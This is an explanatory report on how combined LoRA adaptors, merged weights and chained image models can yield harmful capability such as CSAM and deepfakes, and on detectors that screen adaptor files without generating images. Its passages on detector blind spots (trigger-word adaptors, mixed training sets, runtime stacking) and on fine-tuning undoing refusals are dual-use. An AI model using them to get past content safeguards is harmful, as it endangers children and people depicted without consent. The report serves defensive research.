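# Harmful capability from combined adaptors, merged weights and chained models, and what screening can cover

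## How generative models are modified, combined and shared

A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large set of examples how to produce new images, video or text. Several developers publish such models for anyone to download. Users modify the models, share the modifications and combine them. Single-artifact screening means checking each shared file on its own, or with only its base model, for signs that its maker trained it on harmful material. A file can pass this check and still contribute to harm when someone uses it with other files.

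### Base models, fine-tuning and adaptors

A base model is the openly available generative model that others modify. Two well-known families of open image models are Stable Diffusion, first released in August 2022, and Flux, which the company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Both are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds noise to pictures and the model learns to reverse the process, so it can later turn pure noise into a picture that fits a written prompt. The developer publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million weights, and the main open version of Flux has 12 billion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model at home and change it.

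Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, a user who wants better pictures of livestock might train the model further on images of cows (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand*). Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, and it produces a new model as large as the original. Users call such a complete set of weights a checkpoint.

An adaptor gets much of the same effect from far fewer numbers. The usual kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which researchers first developed for language models. The user freezes the base model's weights and trains only a small addition to them. If the weights of one layer form a matrix W, the adapted layer is

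**W + BA**

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The number of columns in B equals the number of rows in A, and this number is the rank of the adaptor. Here is a case with rank 1:

```
W = | 2  0  1 |     B = | 1 |     A = | 0.5  0  -1 |
    | 1  3  0 |         | 0 |
    | 0  1  1 |         | 2 |

BA = | 0.5  0  -1 |     W + BA = | 2.5  0   0 |
     | 0    0   0 |              | 1    3   0 |
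     | 1    0  -2 |              | 1    1  -1 |
```

The adaptor file stores the six numbers in B and A, but not W. The saving is trivial at this size. In a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, however, W has a million entries, while an adaptor of rank 32 needs only 64,000.

Given the input (1, 1, 1), W alone produces (3, 4, 2) and W + BA produces (2.5, 4, 1). The difference is a multiple of (1, 0, 2), the single column of B, as it would be for any input. A rank-1 adaptor can therefore change a layer's output along only one direction. Higher ranks allow more directions, though still few compared with the size of the layer.

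*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) writes the adapted model as the base weights plus Δ, the whole set of changes across all layers. An adaptor therefore does nothing until someone adds it to a compatible checkpoint, and the same Δ added to different weights gives a different model.

### Direct specialisation, stacking, merging and chaining

Direct specialisation, the case that single-file detectors address, is fine-tuning an adaptor or model on data from the harmful category itself. Suriyakumar and colleagues aim to detect whether someone fine-tuned an adaptor directly on a given category of content, and they state that this leaves out other routes to the same capability.

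When people combine adaptors, merge weights or chain models, each component may be unremarkable on its own. For example, one person might train an adaptor on watercolour paintings and another might train one on lighthouses.

- **Stacking** is loading two or more adaptors on one base model at the same time, as when a user loads both of these to get a lighthouse in watercolour.
- **Merging** is combining the weights of several models or adaptors into one new set of weights, so that a single file now draws watercolour lighthouses.
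- **Chaining** is passing the output of one model or tool to another, so that the result comes from the sequence: one model draws the lighthouse and a second repaints the picture in watercolour.

Combining adaptors, merging weights and chaining models differ in what they leave for a platform to inspect. A combination of adaptors exists only in the memory of the computer that runs it, and the user need not upload anything new. A merge produces a file that a platform can inspect, although its maker may never have trained it on any data. In a chain, every model's weights stay exactly as its developer published them.

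### Two meanings of harmful capability

An image model's harmful capability is its ability to depict something, which depends on which concepts it has learned and whether it can combine them. Filtering a concept out of the training data may not remove that ability. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports preliminary results from an international team that includes the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles. After the team removed about 94 percent of the images of children from the training data, the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

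A language model's harmful capability can mean that it has dangerous knowledge or that it no longer refuses to share it. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this training, even when the new data has nothing to do with those requests. A model altered this way has learned no new facts, and the data that removed its refusals may have been harmless. Searching for traces of harmful training data therefore suits image models much better than language models, and evidence about one kind of model does not automatically apply to the other.

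Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that what counts as harmful also depends on how people will use an adaptor and what a platform will tolerate. A platform might permit adaptors with a moderate tendency towards adult content but refuse any with a tendency towards sexual content involving minors.

### Who handles the components

Base-model developers such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs decide what goes into the original weights and whether to publish them. After publication they have little control over what others add.

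Hosting platforms store and distribute model and adaptor files. The largest is Hugging Face, which carries models of every type, while Civitai specialises in image models and their adaptors. Platforms can inspect uploaded files, but they usually do not see how people use them after download.

Online generation services run the models on their own computers, so they handle the prompt, the chosen components and the finished image. Civitai both hosts model files and runs such a service. Its generation tool uses concept unlearning, which is further training that changes the weights to remove a concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that Civitai still depends on users and outsiders to report harmful models among the files it hosts. However, Hawkins and colleagues cite the company's statement that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material (CSAM),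 and that it removed roughly five to ten models a month.

The last group is people who run models locally. Free programs with graphical interfaces let them load a checkpoint and adaptors without writing code, and they can switch off any filter that comes with the model. Images posted to Civitai often carry metadata listing the models and adaptors used to make them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used this metadata to study the site. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse imagery online, warns in *Harm without limits* (2026) that users can often strip such metadata. The report also notes that adaptors are small, easy to pass on privately and usable offline. In December 2025, the charity's analysts found 202 models on offer on one dark-web forum. Upload checks on a mainstream platform would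 not have covered any of them.

### The scale of sharing

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. About 734,000 of them had appeared within the previous 180 days, or roughly 4,000 a day. Many are not generative models, and most attract little notice. Of 967,002 repositories that were at least 180 days old and at least 300 mebibytes in size, only 66,909 had two or more likes. A platform that screened popular repositories first would have a far shorter initial queue, but it would leave the obscure ones for later.

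These models descend from one another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees through 1.86 million Hugging Face models, following fine-tunes, adaptors, merges and quantisations (copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory). One modest tree, starting from an IBM language model, had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. Merges, which have two or more parents, were considerably rarer than the other forms, but the data covers only relationships that uploaders logged, so it misses merges whose makers did not declare the parents. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30 percent of derivatives have descriptions that mention automatic generation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7 percent of Hugging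 Face downloads go to models derived two or more times.

Most files on Civitai are adaptors, which cannot produce an image until the user combines them with something else. Wagner and Cetinic found 232,164 assets published there between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94 percent were adaptors and 4 percent were checkpoints. Their adaptor count includes some types other than LoRA.

### The scale of harm

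Hawkins and colleagues made the fullest count of openly shared models for depicting real people, in a study of deepfakes (synthetic images of identifiable people that look authentic). They collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 and found 34,439, of which 80 percent were LoRAs. Together the models had been downloaded almost 15 million times. Uploads were unevenly spread across 2,804 accounts. About half had posted only one model, and one had posted 975.

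The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants that were on Civitai and Hugging Face at the end of 2024. They judged 2,083 to be deepfake models. Of these, 96 percent targeted women, and all but 197 were on Civitai. Many had tags or descriptions hinting at sexual use, which the platforms' rules forbade for models of real people. The researchers worked from names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so they would have missed models whose makers disguised the purpose, as well as any shared privately.

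The most recent figures on AI-generated CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). It assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as meeting the legal definition in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The IWF gives a larger total for 2025 in *Harm without limits*, 8,029, which counts both images and videos. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. AI-generated items were still a small proportion of all the abuse material IWF analysts dealt with.

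The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for CSAM reports, received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. A report is not the same unit as an image, and both organisations count what people found, which depends on how hard they looked. The totals show that the harm is growing, but because they include material made by any method, a platform cannot use them to work out how much came from directly specialised adaptors and how much from stacks, merges or chains.

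### Why testing by generating outputs is restricted

Developers test what their models can do by prompting them and reviewing the outputs, often through red teaming, in which testers act as hostile users. A clean result covers only the prompts tried, so testers have to keep revising their prompts and reviewing the new outputs.

That effort is hard to repeat for every file on a platform. Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of newly trained LoRAs in a single month. Reviewing 200,000 of them at ten minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that reviewing hateful or intimate material strains reviewers psychologically, and that few people have the expertise to judge outputs about subjects such as biological weapons. For most harms, these problems make review slower and more expensive, but a platform can still test a sample.

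CSAM is different because testing a model's ability to generate it may itself be a crime. In several jurisdictions, including the United States, attempting to generate such material is illegal regardless of intent. Mithani reports that, as of September 2025, companies and researchers who wanted to test their models in this way had no federal protection. Arkansas had made an exception for adversarial testing in its state law, but this did not protect testers from federal prosecution. When one of their own models performed badly, engineers at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, had to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review the material, which slowed their work.

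British developers could also be criminally liable for creating child abuse material, even in a safety test, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* set out a plan to designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers. This would help the bodies that ministers choose, but would not by itself let every hosting platform test every upload.

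The Tech Coalition, an industry body, suggests in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* that testers concentrate on content and scenarios they can lawfully examine. This gives indirect evidence at best, since someone still has to infer from the lawful outputs what the model would do with an unlawful request. A platform without authorisation can also examine the file itself, by analysing its weights and the activations it causes inside the base model before any image is generated.

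## What screening a single adaptor can establish

### The screening task

Suriyakumar and colleagues treat inspecting an adaptor as a classification problem. Given a base model and an adaptor, Δ, a screener must predict whether the adaptor's maker trained it directly on a given harmful category. The screener may read the weights and run parts of the model, but may not generate an image. A useful method must also need little enough compute to run on every upload, and it should respond to what the adaptor has learned rather than to incidental traces of the training process.

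The researchers call screening a single adaptor "a narrower problem within broader capability assessment". It excludes stacking, merging and chaining, so a pass covers how one file was trained but not what that file can do in combination with others.

Screening also covers only what the adaptor was trained to draw, not everything the adapted model can draw. Suppose a base model can already draw ships, and someone adds an adaptor trained on lighthouses. The adapted model can draw both, but Δ reflects only the lighthouse training. A screener looking for ship adaptors would be right to pass the file. It is an open question whether similar methods could assess a base model on its own, partly because labelled examples would be harder to find.

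### Descriptions, metadata and file hashes

The easiest evidence to collect is a file's metadata, which comes from the uploader and the training software. It can be very useful when uploaders advertise what they have made, as in the deepfake study by Hawkins and colleagues, which relied on public metadata. However, Civitai relies mainly on labels such as "mature content", which Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Lurks Within?* as loosely defined, inconsistently applied and easy to get around.

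Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, measured how much adaptor files disclose by collecting the descriptions and embedded metadata of 63,288 image adaptors from one large hosting platform (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*). The amount of detail depended mostly on the training program the maker had used. One program, used for 21 percent of the files, writes a detailed record that includes information about the training images and their captions. Another, used for 45 percent, records little more than the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word, which users put in a prompt to call up the trained subject.

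Of the 13,224 adaptors with detailed records, only 22 combined the two training choices that the researchers considered most typical of a hidden function. Hidden functions could be rare, or people who hide them may not leave records. Uploaders can edit or delete metadata, so a lack of warning signs is only weak evidence that a file is safe, though incriminating metadata is still good evidence against it.

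Metadata does reliably identify an adaptor's base-model family, which matters because both of the detectors described below require a separate classifier for each base model. The researchers could identify the family for 98 percent of the adaptors. Flux accounted for 69 percent of the collection, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL, a larger successor to version 1.5) for 19 percent and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for only 4 percent.

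A platform can also compare each upload with a list of known harmful files by computing a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. A match is strong evidence and takes very little computation to find. However, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that cryptographic hashes detect exact copies but not files with minor modifications. Hash matching also cannot detect a harmful adaptor that nobody has reported yet.

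### How Gaussian probing works

Gaussian probing classifies an adaptor by the internal activations it produces on random noise. Activations are the numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next. The method of Suriyakumar and colleagues has five steps:

1. Load the adaptor into its base model, without a prompt.
2. Feed in many samples of random noise drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
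3. Record the activations at chosen layers while the model begins to process the noise, at 30 points in the denoising sequence.
4. Average the recordings across the noise samples to get one profile for the adaptor.
5. Give the profile to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

If z₁ to zₘ are the noise samples and H(Δ; z) is the recording that adaptor Δ produces on sample z, the profile is

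**Ψ(Δ) ≈ (1/m) × [H(Δ; z₁) + … + H(Δ; zₘ)]**

Any single recording reflects both the adaptor and the particular noise used as input. Averaging over many samples cancels much of the noise's effect and leaves what the adaptor does consistently. The researchers prove that the average converges to a fixed value as m grows. They also prove that a suitable classifier will eventually sort harmful and harmless adaptors correctly if a clear margin separates their profiles. This second proof assumes the margin exists, so only experiments can show whether it does.

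According to Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, the team never runs the model to the end, so it produces no image. The researchers also chose not to search for noise samples that would separate the classes more sharply. Such a search might lead to inputs that would produce illegal images, and a court might treat the search as intent to generate them.

### What the classifier responds to

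A classifier can score well for the wrong reasons. For instance, if all the harmful adaptors in an experiment come from a few datasets, it may learn to recognise those datasets instead of the harmful subject. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested for this with adaptors they trained themselves, some on ordinary pictures and some on adult sexual content. They varied the rank, the length of training and other settings at random so that the classifier could not use them to tell the two groups apart.

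They then asked whether a classifier could tell apart two datasets of the same class. A classifier that responds only to content should fail this test but still distinguish an ordinary dataset from an adult one. Gaussian probing behaved this way on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the main open version of Flux. A rival classifier, which used a compressed copy of the adaptor's raw weights, could tell datasets apart whether or not their classes matched. On SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to use both content and other differences between datasets.

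When the researchers tested on entire datasets withheld from training, Gaussian probing did better than the raw-weight classifier on SDXL but worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev. They still prefer probing because they expect a signal based on dataset quirks to fail once uploaders change their habits.

The researchers illustrated the risk with about 1,000 SDXL adaptors from Civitai. The raw-weight classifier and Gaussian probing both initially had an AUROC of about 0.92. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the makers of adult adaptors tended to use higher ranks and larger weight changes, and a classifier given only the size of each layer's change did about as well as the raw-weight classifier. When the researchers rescaled every layer's change to the same size, the raw-weight classifier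 fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This is good evidence that Gaussian probing does not depend on the size of the changes, but it does not rule out other shortcuts.

How many harmful adaptors a screener catches also depends on which parts of the model it probes. An adaptor may alter the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, and leave the image-drawing component unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, probing both components raised recall, the share of harmful adaptors flagged, by 28 percentage points over probing the better one alone. The gains on the newer models were smaller.

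### Results on CSAM-specialised adaptors

For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to adaptors specialised for CSAM but kept custody of all the material. The comparison groups were around 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from Civitai. A separate classifier for each base model sorted adaptors into three classes. The researchers averaged each classifier's results over five rounds, holding back a different portion of the files for testing each time.

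| Base model | CSAM-specialised adaptors | Noise samples per adaptor | Recall | Ordinary adaptors flagged as CSAM | Adult adaptors flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 100% | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | 100% | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 100% | 4.21% | 1.90% |

Zewe's article describes the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying these models. That figure is the recall, which doesn't measure how many harmless files the classifier also flagged. The raw-weight classifier did poorly at separating CSAM adaptors from the others, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. Its input was very long, and its training data contained few harmful examples.

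Of the adaptors flagged in the last two columns of the table, Suriyakumar and colleagues regard the ordinary ones as classifier errors. Some of the adult ones, however, may have had CSAM among their training images, in which case the classifier was right and the Civitai label was wrong. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a classifier error, so the researchers recommend following up on the flagged adult adaptors.

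FLUX.1-dev has the highest error rate on ordinary adaptors. The researchers used only four noise samples for this model because of computing limits and security restrictions around the harmful files. More samples might lower the error rate, but nobody has yet shown this. The question matters because Flux adaptors made up more than two-thirds of the files in the AI Security Institute's survey.

### The leading-direction fingerprint

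Gaussian probing needs a graphics processor to run the base model and confirmed harmful adaptors to train its classifier. Few organisations can lawfully hold such adaptors. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence of adapting, possessing or supplying a model optimised to create CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. Ministers can authorise testers to possess such models.

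Africa and colleagues developed a method that avoids both requirements. It reads the adaptor's weights without running any model, and it learns from harmless adaptors that vary along a related but lawful dimension. Its fingerprint of an adaptor, u₁, is the strongest output direction of the adaptor's weight change in each layer.

To find it, the researchers use a standard operation called singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, strongest first:

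**BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …**

Each part has an input pattern v (its right singular vector), an output direction u (its left singular vector) and a strength σ. When the layer's input resembles v, the part pushes the layer's output along u.

The rank-1 adaptor in the earlier example has only one part. Its B was the column (1, 0, 2) and its A was the row (0.5, 0, −1). Scaling each to length 1 gives

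```
u1 = (0.447, 0,  0.894)      the direction it adds to the output
v1 = (0.447, 0, -0.894)      the input pattern it responds to
σ1 = 2.5                     the strength
```

Doubling every number in BA would raise σ₁ to 5 and leave u₁ unchanged. The fingerprint therefore doesn't depend on the overall size of a weight change, a factor that had caused errors in the raw-weight classifier.

The left vector, u₁, carries the subject because it is the direction in which the adaptor pushes the image. An adaptor that draws lighthouses has to push the image towards a lighthouse whatever the trigger word. Its maker can choose almost any word, and that choice affects the input pattern v₁. For an idealised adaptor that responds to one cue and adds one subject, the researchers prove that u₁ recovers the subject's direction exactly. Their measurements agree with this account. In a test with seven subject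 categories, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.979 using u₁ and 0.822 using v₁, and using both vectors was no better than using u₁ alone.

Real adaptors usually have a rank above 1, so u₁ captures only part of the weight change. Adding the second and third output directions raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.985. But that test used adaptors each trained on a single concept. An adaptor that learned several subjects might spread them over several directions, and the strongest direction may not be the one a screener cares about.

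### Testing the fingerprint on harmless adaptors

Africa and colleagues trained no harmful adaptors. Their benchmark for Stable Diffusion 1.5 contains 957 adaptors in seven categories, covering faces of different ages, animal genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. A simple classifier using u₁ reached an average AUROC of 0.976 across the categories. When they shuffled the labels, this fell to 0.50, the level of chance, as expected if the classifier had relied on a real relationship between u₁ and the labels. The fingerprint also gave almost no information about an adaptor's rank, learning rate or training algorithm, so the classifier was not just detecting differences in training settings.

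Age is the closest lawful proxy for the child-related part of CSAM. The researchers used 300 adaptors trained on synthetic faces of adults, young people or children, and the classifier separated the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Separate classifiers reached 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of Flux.

All the faces came from one dataset. This prevents the classifier from using differences in image quality between sources, but it also means the test doesn't show how well the result would carry over to pictures from elsewhere. A bird detector scored 0.957 when trained on two image sources together, but only 0.77 or 0.85 when trained on one and tested on the other, depending on which was used for training. Those lower scores are still well above chance, so u₁ does carry information about the subject, but a platform should expect lower scores on uploads than in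 a controlled benchmark.

Most uploads have nothing to do with age, so a detector that assigned every one to an age group would be useless. The researchers tested the age detector on 627 adaptors for birds, scenes and other unrelated content. The probability it gave the most likely age group averaged 0.367, barely above the 0.333 of an even split, and never exceeded 0.7, the threshold for a confident answer. It also gave no confident answers on 100 adaptors trained on people without age labels, so it was not simply reacting to faces.

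A further experiment used 270 adaptors trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, with the share of child images ranging from 10 to 90 percent. Although the detector was trained only on unmixed examples, its child score rose steadily with the share of child images (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfectly consistent ordering). The score crossed the midpoint when about 55 percent of the images showed children. A platform that used the midpoint as its cut-off would therefore pass many adaptors trained on a substantial minority of child images. Catching these would require a lower threshold, which would produce more false alarms.

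In a related test, the researchers mixed faces into the training images of adaptors for other subjects. A classifier distinguished these adaptors from unmixed ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 when faces made up 5 to 10 percent of the images, and perfectly when they made up 50 percent.

The fingerprint also still worked when the researchers rescaled the weights, stored them at lower precision or added random noise. It worked less well on adaptors that reveal their subject only in response to a particular word, with an AUROC of 0.83 for age overall but 0.96 for the child group. The paper compares the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The researchers found two other evasion techniques moderately effective and withheld the details.

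These results support using u₁ to identify an adaptor's subject, but the subject here is age, not abuse. A lawful adaptor for illustrating children's books would probably score high on an age detector. A platform would therefore need separate evidence of sexual content before treating such a score as a sign of CSAM, and Africa and colleagues have not tested the fingerprint on adaptors that combine both subjects. They also have not tested it on the text encoder, so it may miss adaptors that change only that component.

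### Using both methods together

Africa and colleagues also ran Gaussian probing on the same harmless adaptors. The u₁ fingerprint was better on age, with an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.967, and much better on animal genus, with 0.987 against 0.860. On the full set of seven categories, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher, at 0.986 against 0.976. It did better on birds, scenes and textures, while the fingerprint did better on the rest.

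Combining u₁ with Gaussian probing raised the AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995. The gain is easier to see in balanced accuracy, the average share of each category that a classifier labels correctly. On the 860 adaptors for which the researchers compared the combinations, u₁ alone reached 0.74 and Gaussian probing alone 0.82. Averaging their outputs or joining their inputs raised this to between 0.88 and 0.90. The two methods make partly different mistakes, so a platform benefits from using one as a second check on the other.

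The fingerprint needs only ordinary processors, so a platform could compute it for every upload and run Gaussian probing only on files that look suspicious. However, a harmful file that the fingerprint missed would never reach the second test. Running both tests on every upload would avoid this but take more compute.

### Audits that need example images

An auditor can also test whether a model has learned one particular concept, such as a named cartoon character. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the auditor adds known noise to a few pictures of the concept and measures how well the fine-tuned model and its base model each predict that noise. If fine-tuning has taught the model the concept, its error on these pictures should fall relative to the base model's. The auditor repeats the comparison with unrelated pictures to find the normal difference between the two models, then checks whether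 the difference on the concept pictures is unusual.

With ten pictures per concept, the method was 92 percent accurate both on models of celebrities and on models of cartoon characters. The best methods that generated images and examined them reached 75 and 79 percent. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent on 690 models that users had shared on Civitai. The method is a practical option for a platform that wants to enforce a ban on models of a specific person, and it generates no new pictures.

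This test does not suit CSAM, because the auditor would need pictures of the abuse to run it. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject the method as unlawful for this reason. The law on possession varies between jurisdictions and is changing. In October 2026 a US appeals court held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home, if they depict no real person and never leave the house. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling narrow by design and argues that it would fail in Britain. The ruling gives little support to a company that audits other people's uploads, because the company's position is very different from that of a person at home.

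Other proposals would use neither prompts nor images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) combines several ways of inspecting a fine-tuned model's weights and internal behaviour, but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

### How many harmful files a perfect test score could miss

A recall of 100 percent on 18 adaptors is compatible with a detector that misses some. Suppose the true miss rate is p. The chance of catching all of n independent adaptors is then

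**(1 − p)ⁿ**

The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate p at which the chance of a perfect score falls to 5 percent. At any higher miss rate, a perfect score would be even less likely. The bound is close to 3/n, a rule that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

The rule gives an upper bound of about 17 percent for the 18 adaptors on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 9 percent for the 34 on SDXL, and 4 percent for the 74 on FLUX.1-dev. Eypasch states the rule for samples above 30, so the first figure is rough, and solving the equation exactly gives 15 percent. The true rates may be far lower, but a platform that relied on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 result could not rule out that the detector misses one harmful adaptor in seven.

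Each base model has its own classifier, so it would be wrong to pool the three samples into one of 126 and claim a bound of 2.4 percent. Even the separate bounds assume that the adaptors are independent of one another and typical of what people will upload. If one person made several adaptors, or several makers used the same images, the sample contains less information than the same number of independent adaptors would. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not disclose where the adaptors came from, for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check this. They present the result as evidence that the classes are separable under current data conditions, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in deployment.

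The same rule applies to false alarms. The age detector gave no confident answers on 627 unrelated adaptors, which puts its rate of confident false alarms on similar content below about 0.5 percent. For the 100 adaptors trained on people, the upper bound is 3 percent.

### How many flags would be correct

When harmful files are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. On a platform with 100,000 adaptors, of which 100 are harmful, a detector with full recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would flag all 100 harmful files and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 9 percent of those 1,099 flags would be correct.

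The false positive rate makes a large difference:

| False positive rate | Harmful files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 4.21% | 100 | about 4,206 | 2% |

The last row uses the rate measured for Gaussian probing on ordinary FLUX.1-dev adaptors. The number of harmful files is hypothetical, and no platform knows how many it has. If there were only 10 harmful files, the share of flags that are correct in the middle row would fall to about 1 percent.

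A detector at this level is still valuable. With the 1 percent rate, it cuts the number of files to review from 100,000 to 1,099, and about one in 11 of those is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all files. At ten minutes a file, the review would take about 183 hours instead of nearly 17,000. Deleting every flagged file automatically would be much harder to defend, because the platform would remove ten lawful adaptors for each harmful one.

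Reviewers cannot confirm a CSAM flag by generating an image. They can read the metadata, look at the sample pictures the uploader posted, examine the account's other files, or refer the adaptor to an organisation with authority to test it. The platform can hold back a new upload in the meantime, so an innocent uploader's file is delayed rather than deleted.

Requiring a second detector to agree would also reduce the number of false alarms. If two detectors each had a 1 percent false positive rate and their errors were independent, only about 10 harmless files would fail both tests, and 91 percent of the files that failed both would be harmful. If they always made the same errors, that share would stay at 9 percent. The errors of Gaussian probing and u₁ overlap partly, but the experiments on harmless adaptors do not show how much. Requiring both to agree would also let more harmful adaptors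 through, since each would escape if either detector missed it. Two detectors that each caught 95 percent of harmful files, with independent misses, would together catch about 90 percent.

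## Several adaptors loaded at once

Gaussian probing and the leading-direction fingerprint both examine one adaptor at a time. People who make images often load several at once, such as one each for a character, a garment and a painting style. The resulting model has weights that no single-file check has examined, even if every file passed.

### How stacking works

The usual way to stack adaptors is to add their weight changes together. With k adaptors, a layer whose original weights are W becomes

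**W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + … + wₖBₖAₖ**

Each BᵢAᵢ is the weight change stored in one adaptor file, and each wᵢ sets that adaptor's strength, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full effect. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this weighted sum as a dominant approach and notes that people typically find suitable strengths by trial and error.

In the earlier example, the layer turned the input (1, 1, 1) into (3, 4, 2), and the rank-1 adaptor added (−0.5, 0, −1). Suppose a second adaptor adds (0, 2, 0) to the same input:

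```
Strengths 1 and 1:    (3, 4, 2) + (-0.5,  0, -1)   + (0, 2, 0) = (2.5,  6, 1)
Strengths 0.5 and 1:  (3, 4, 2) + (-0.25, 0, -0.5) + (0, 2, 0) = (2.75, 6, 1.5)
```

The same two adaptors give a different model for every choice of strengths. The user sets the strengths at run time, so a platform has no combined file to scan or hash unless the user saves the result.

Some methods never sum the adaptors' weights at all. Zhong and colleagues proposed two of them. LoRA Switch activates one adaptor at a time and rotates through the set during image generation. LoRA Composite runs the model separately with each adaptor at every step and averages the predictions. In both methods, the adaptors affect each other only through the unfinished image. A platform that summed the weights to test the combination would therefore be testing a model that the user never ran.

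### Joining concepts learned separately

Suppose one adaptor was trained on pictures of a particular cat and another on pictures of a particular jacket. A user who loads both can often generate a picture of the cat wearing the jacket, even though neither training set contains one.

Part of the explanation is cross-attention, the mechanism that connects the prompt to the image. At each step, the model calculates how strongly each word should influence each region of the image. The word "cat" mostly affects one region, and "jacket" affects part of the same region. The adaptors supply the details of the particular cat and jacket. The base model, trained on many images of clothed figures, can supply the general way a garment sits on a body.

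In *CLoRA*, Meral, Simsar and colleagues (2024) produced pictures of this kind by combining a cat adaptor with a clothing adaptor. They also combined three adaptors, for a panda, a shoe and a plant. Their method leaves the adaptor files unchanged and guides the model's attention during image generation.

### Evidence from filtered training data

The main safety evidence on concept fusion comes from research on training data. Child-safety organisations recommend removing images of children from training sets that include adult sexual content. Removing only CSAM may not be enough, because a model that has learned the two concepts separately might combine them.

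Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how much protection this filtering gives. Their paper is the full study behind the preliminary results Mithani reported. They used a child wearing glasses as a lawful proxy for CSAM. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see them as a child.

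The researchers compared more than 20 automated ways of finding images of children. The best found 94 percent of them in one dataset, but it also flagged 35 percent of the images without children. They then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, with and without filtering. They estimated that filtering left at least 9,800 images of children in the smaller dataset of 2.3 million images, and about 519,000 in the larger one of 34.3 million.

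Human raters judged whether the models' outputs showed a child wearing glasses. If a share r of outputs succeed, the chance of at least one success in n queries is

**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest number of queries for which the chance of at least one success reaches 95 percent. The filtered models needed 12 queries when trained on the smaller dataset and 9 when trained on the larger one. Those figures imply that roughly 23 and 30 percent of the outputs succeeded.

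Filtering had some effect. Raters were much less confident that the outputs showed a child wearing glasses, and the people in the successful images looked more than seven years older on average. Fine-tuning then reversed most of this. The researchers trained an adaptor for each filtered model on ordinary pictures of children, not selected for glasses. With its adaptor, the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset needed only one more query than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other filtered model needed no more than its counterpart. The age difference fell to about three years.

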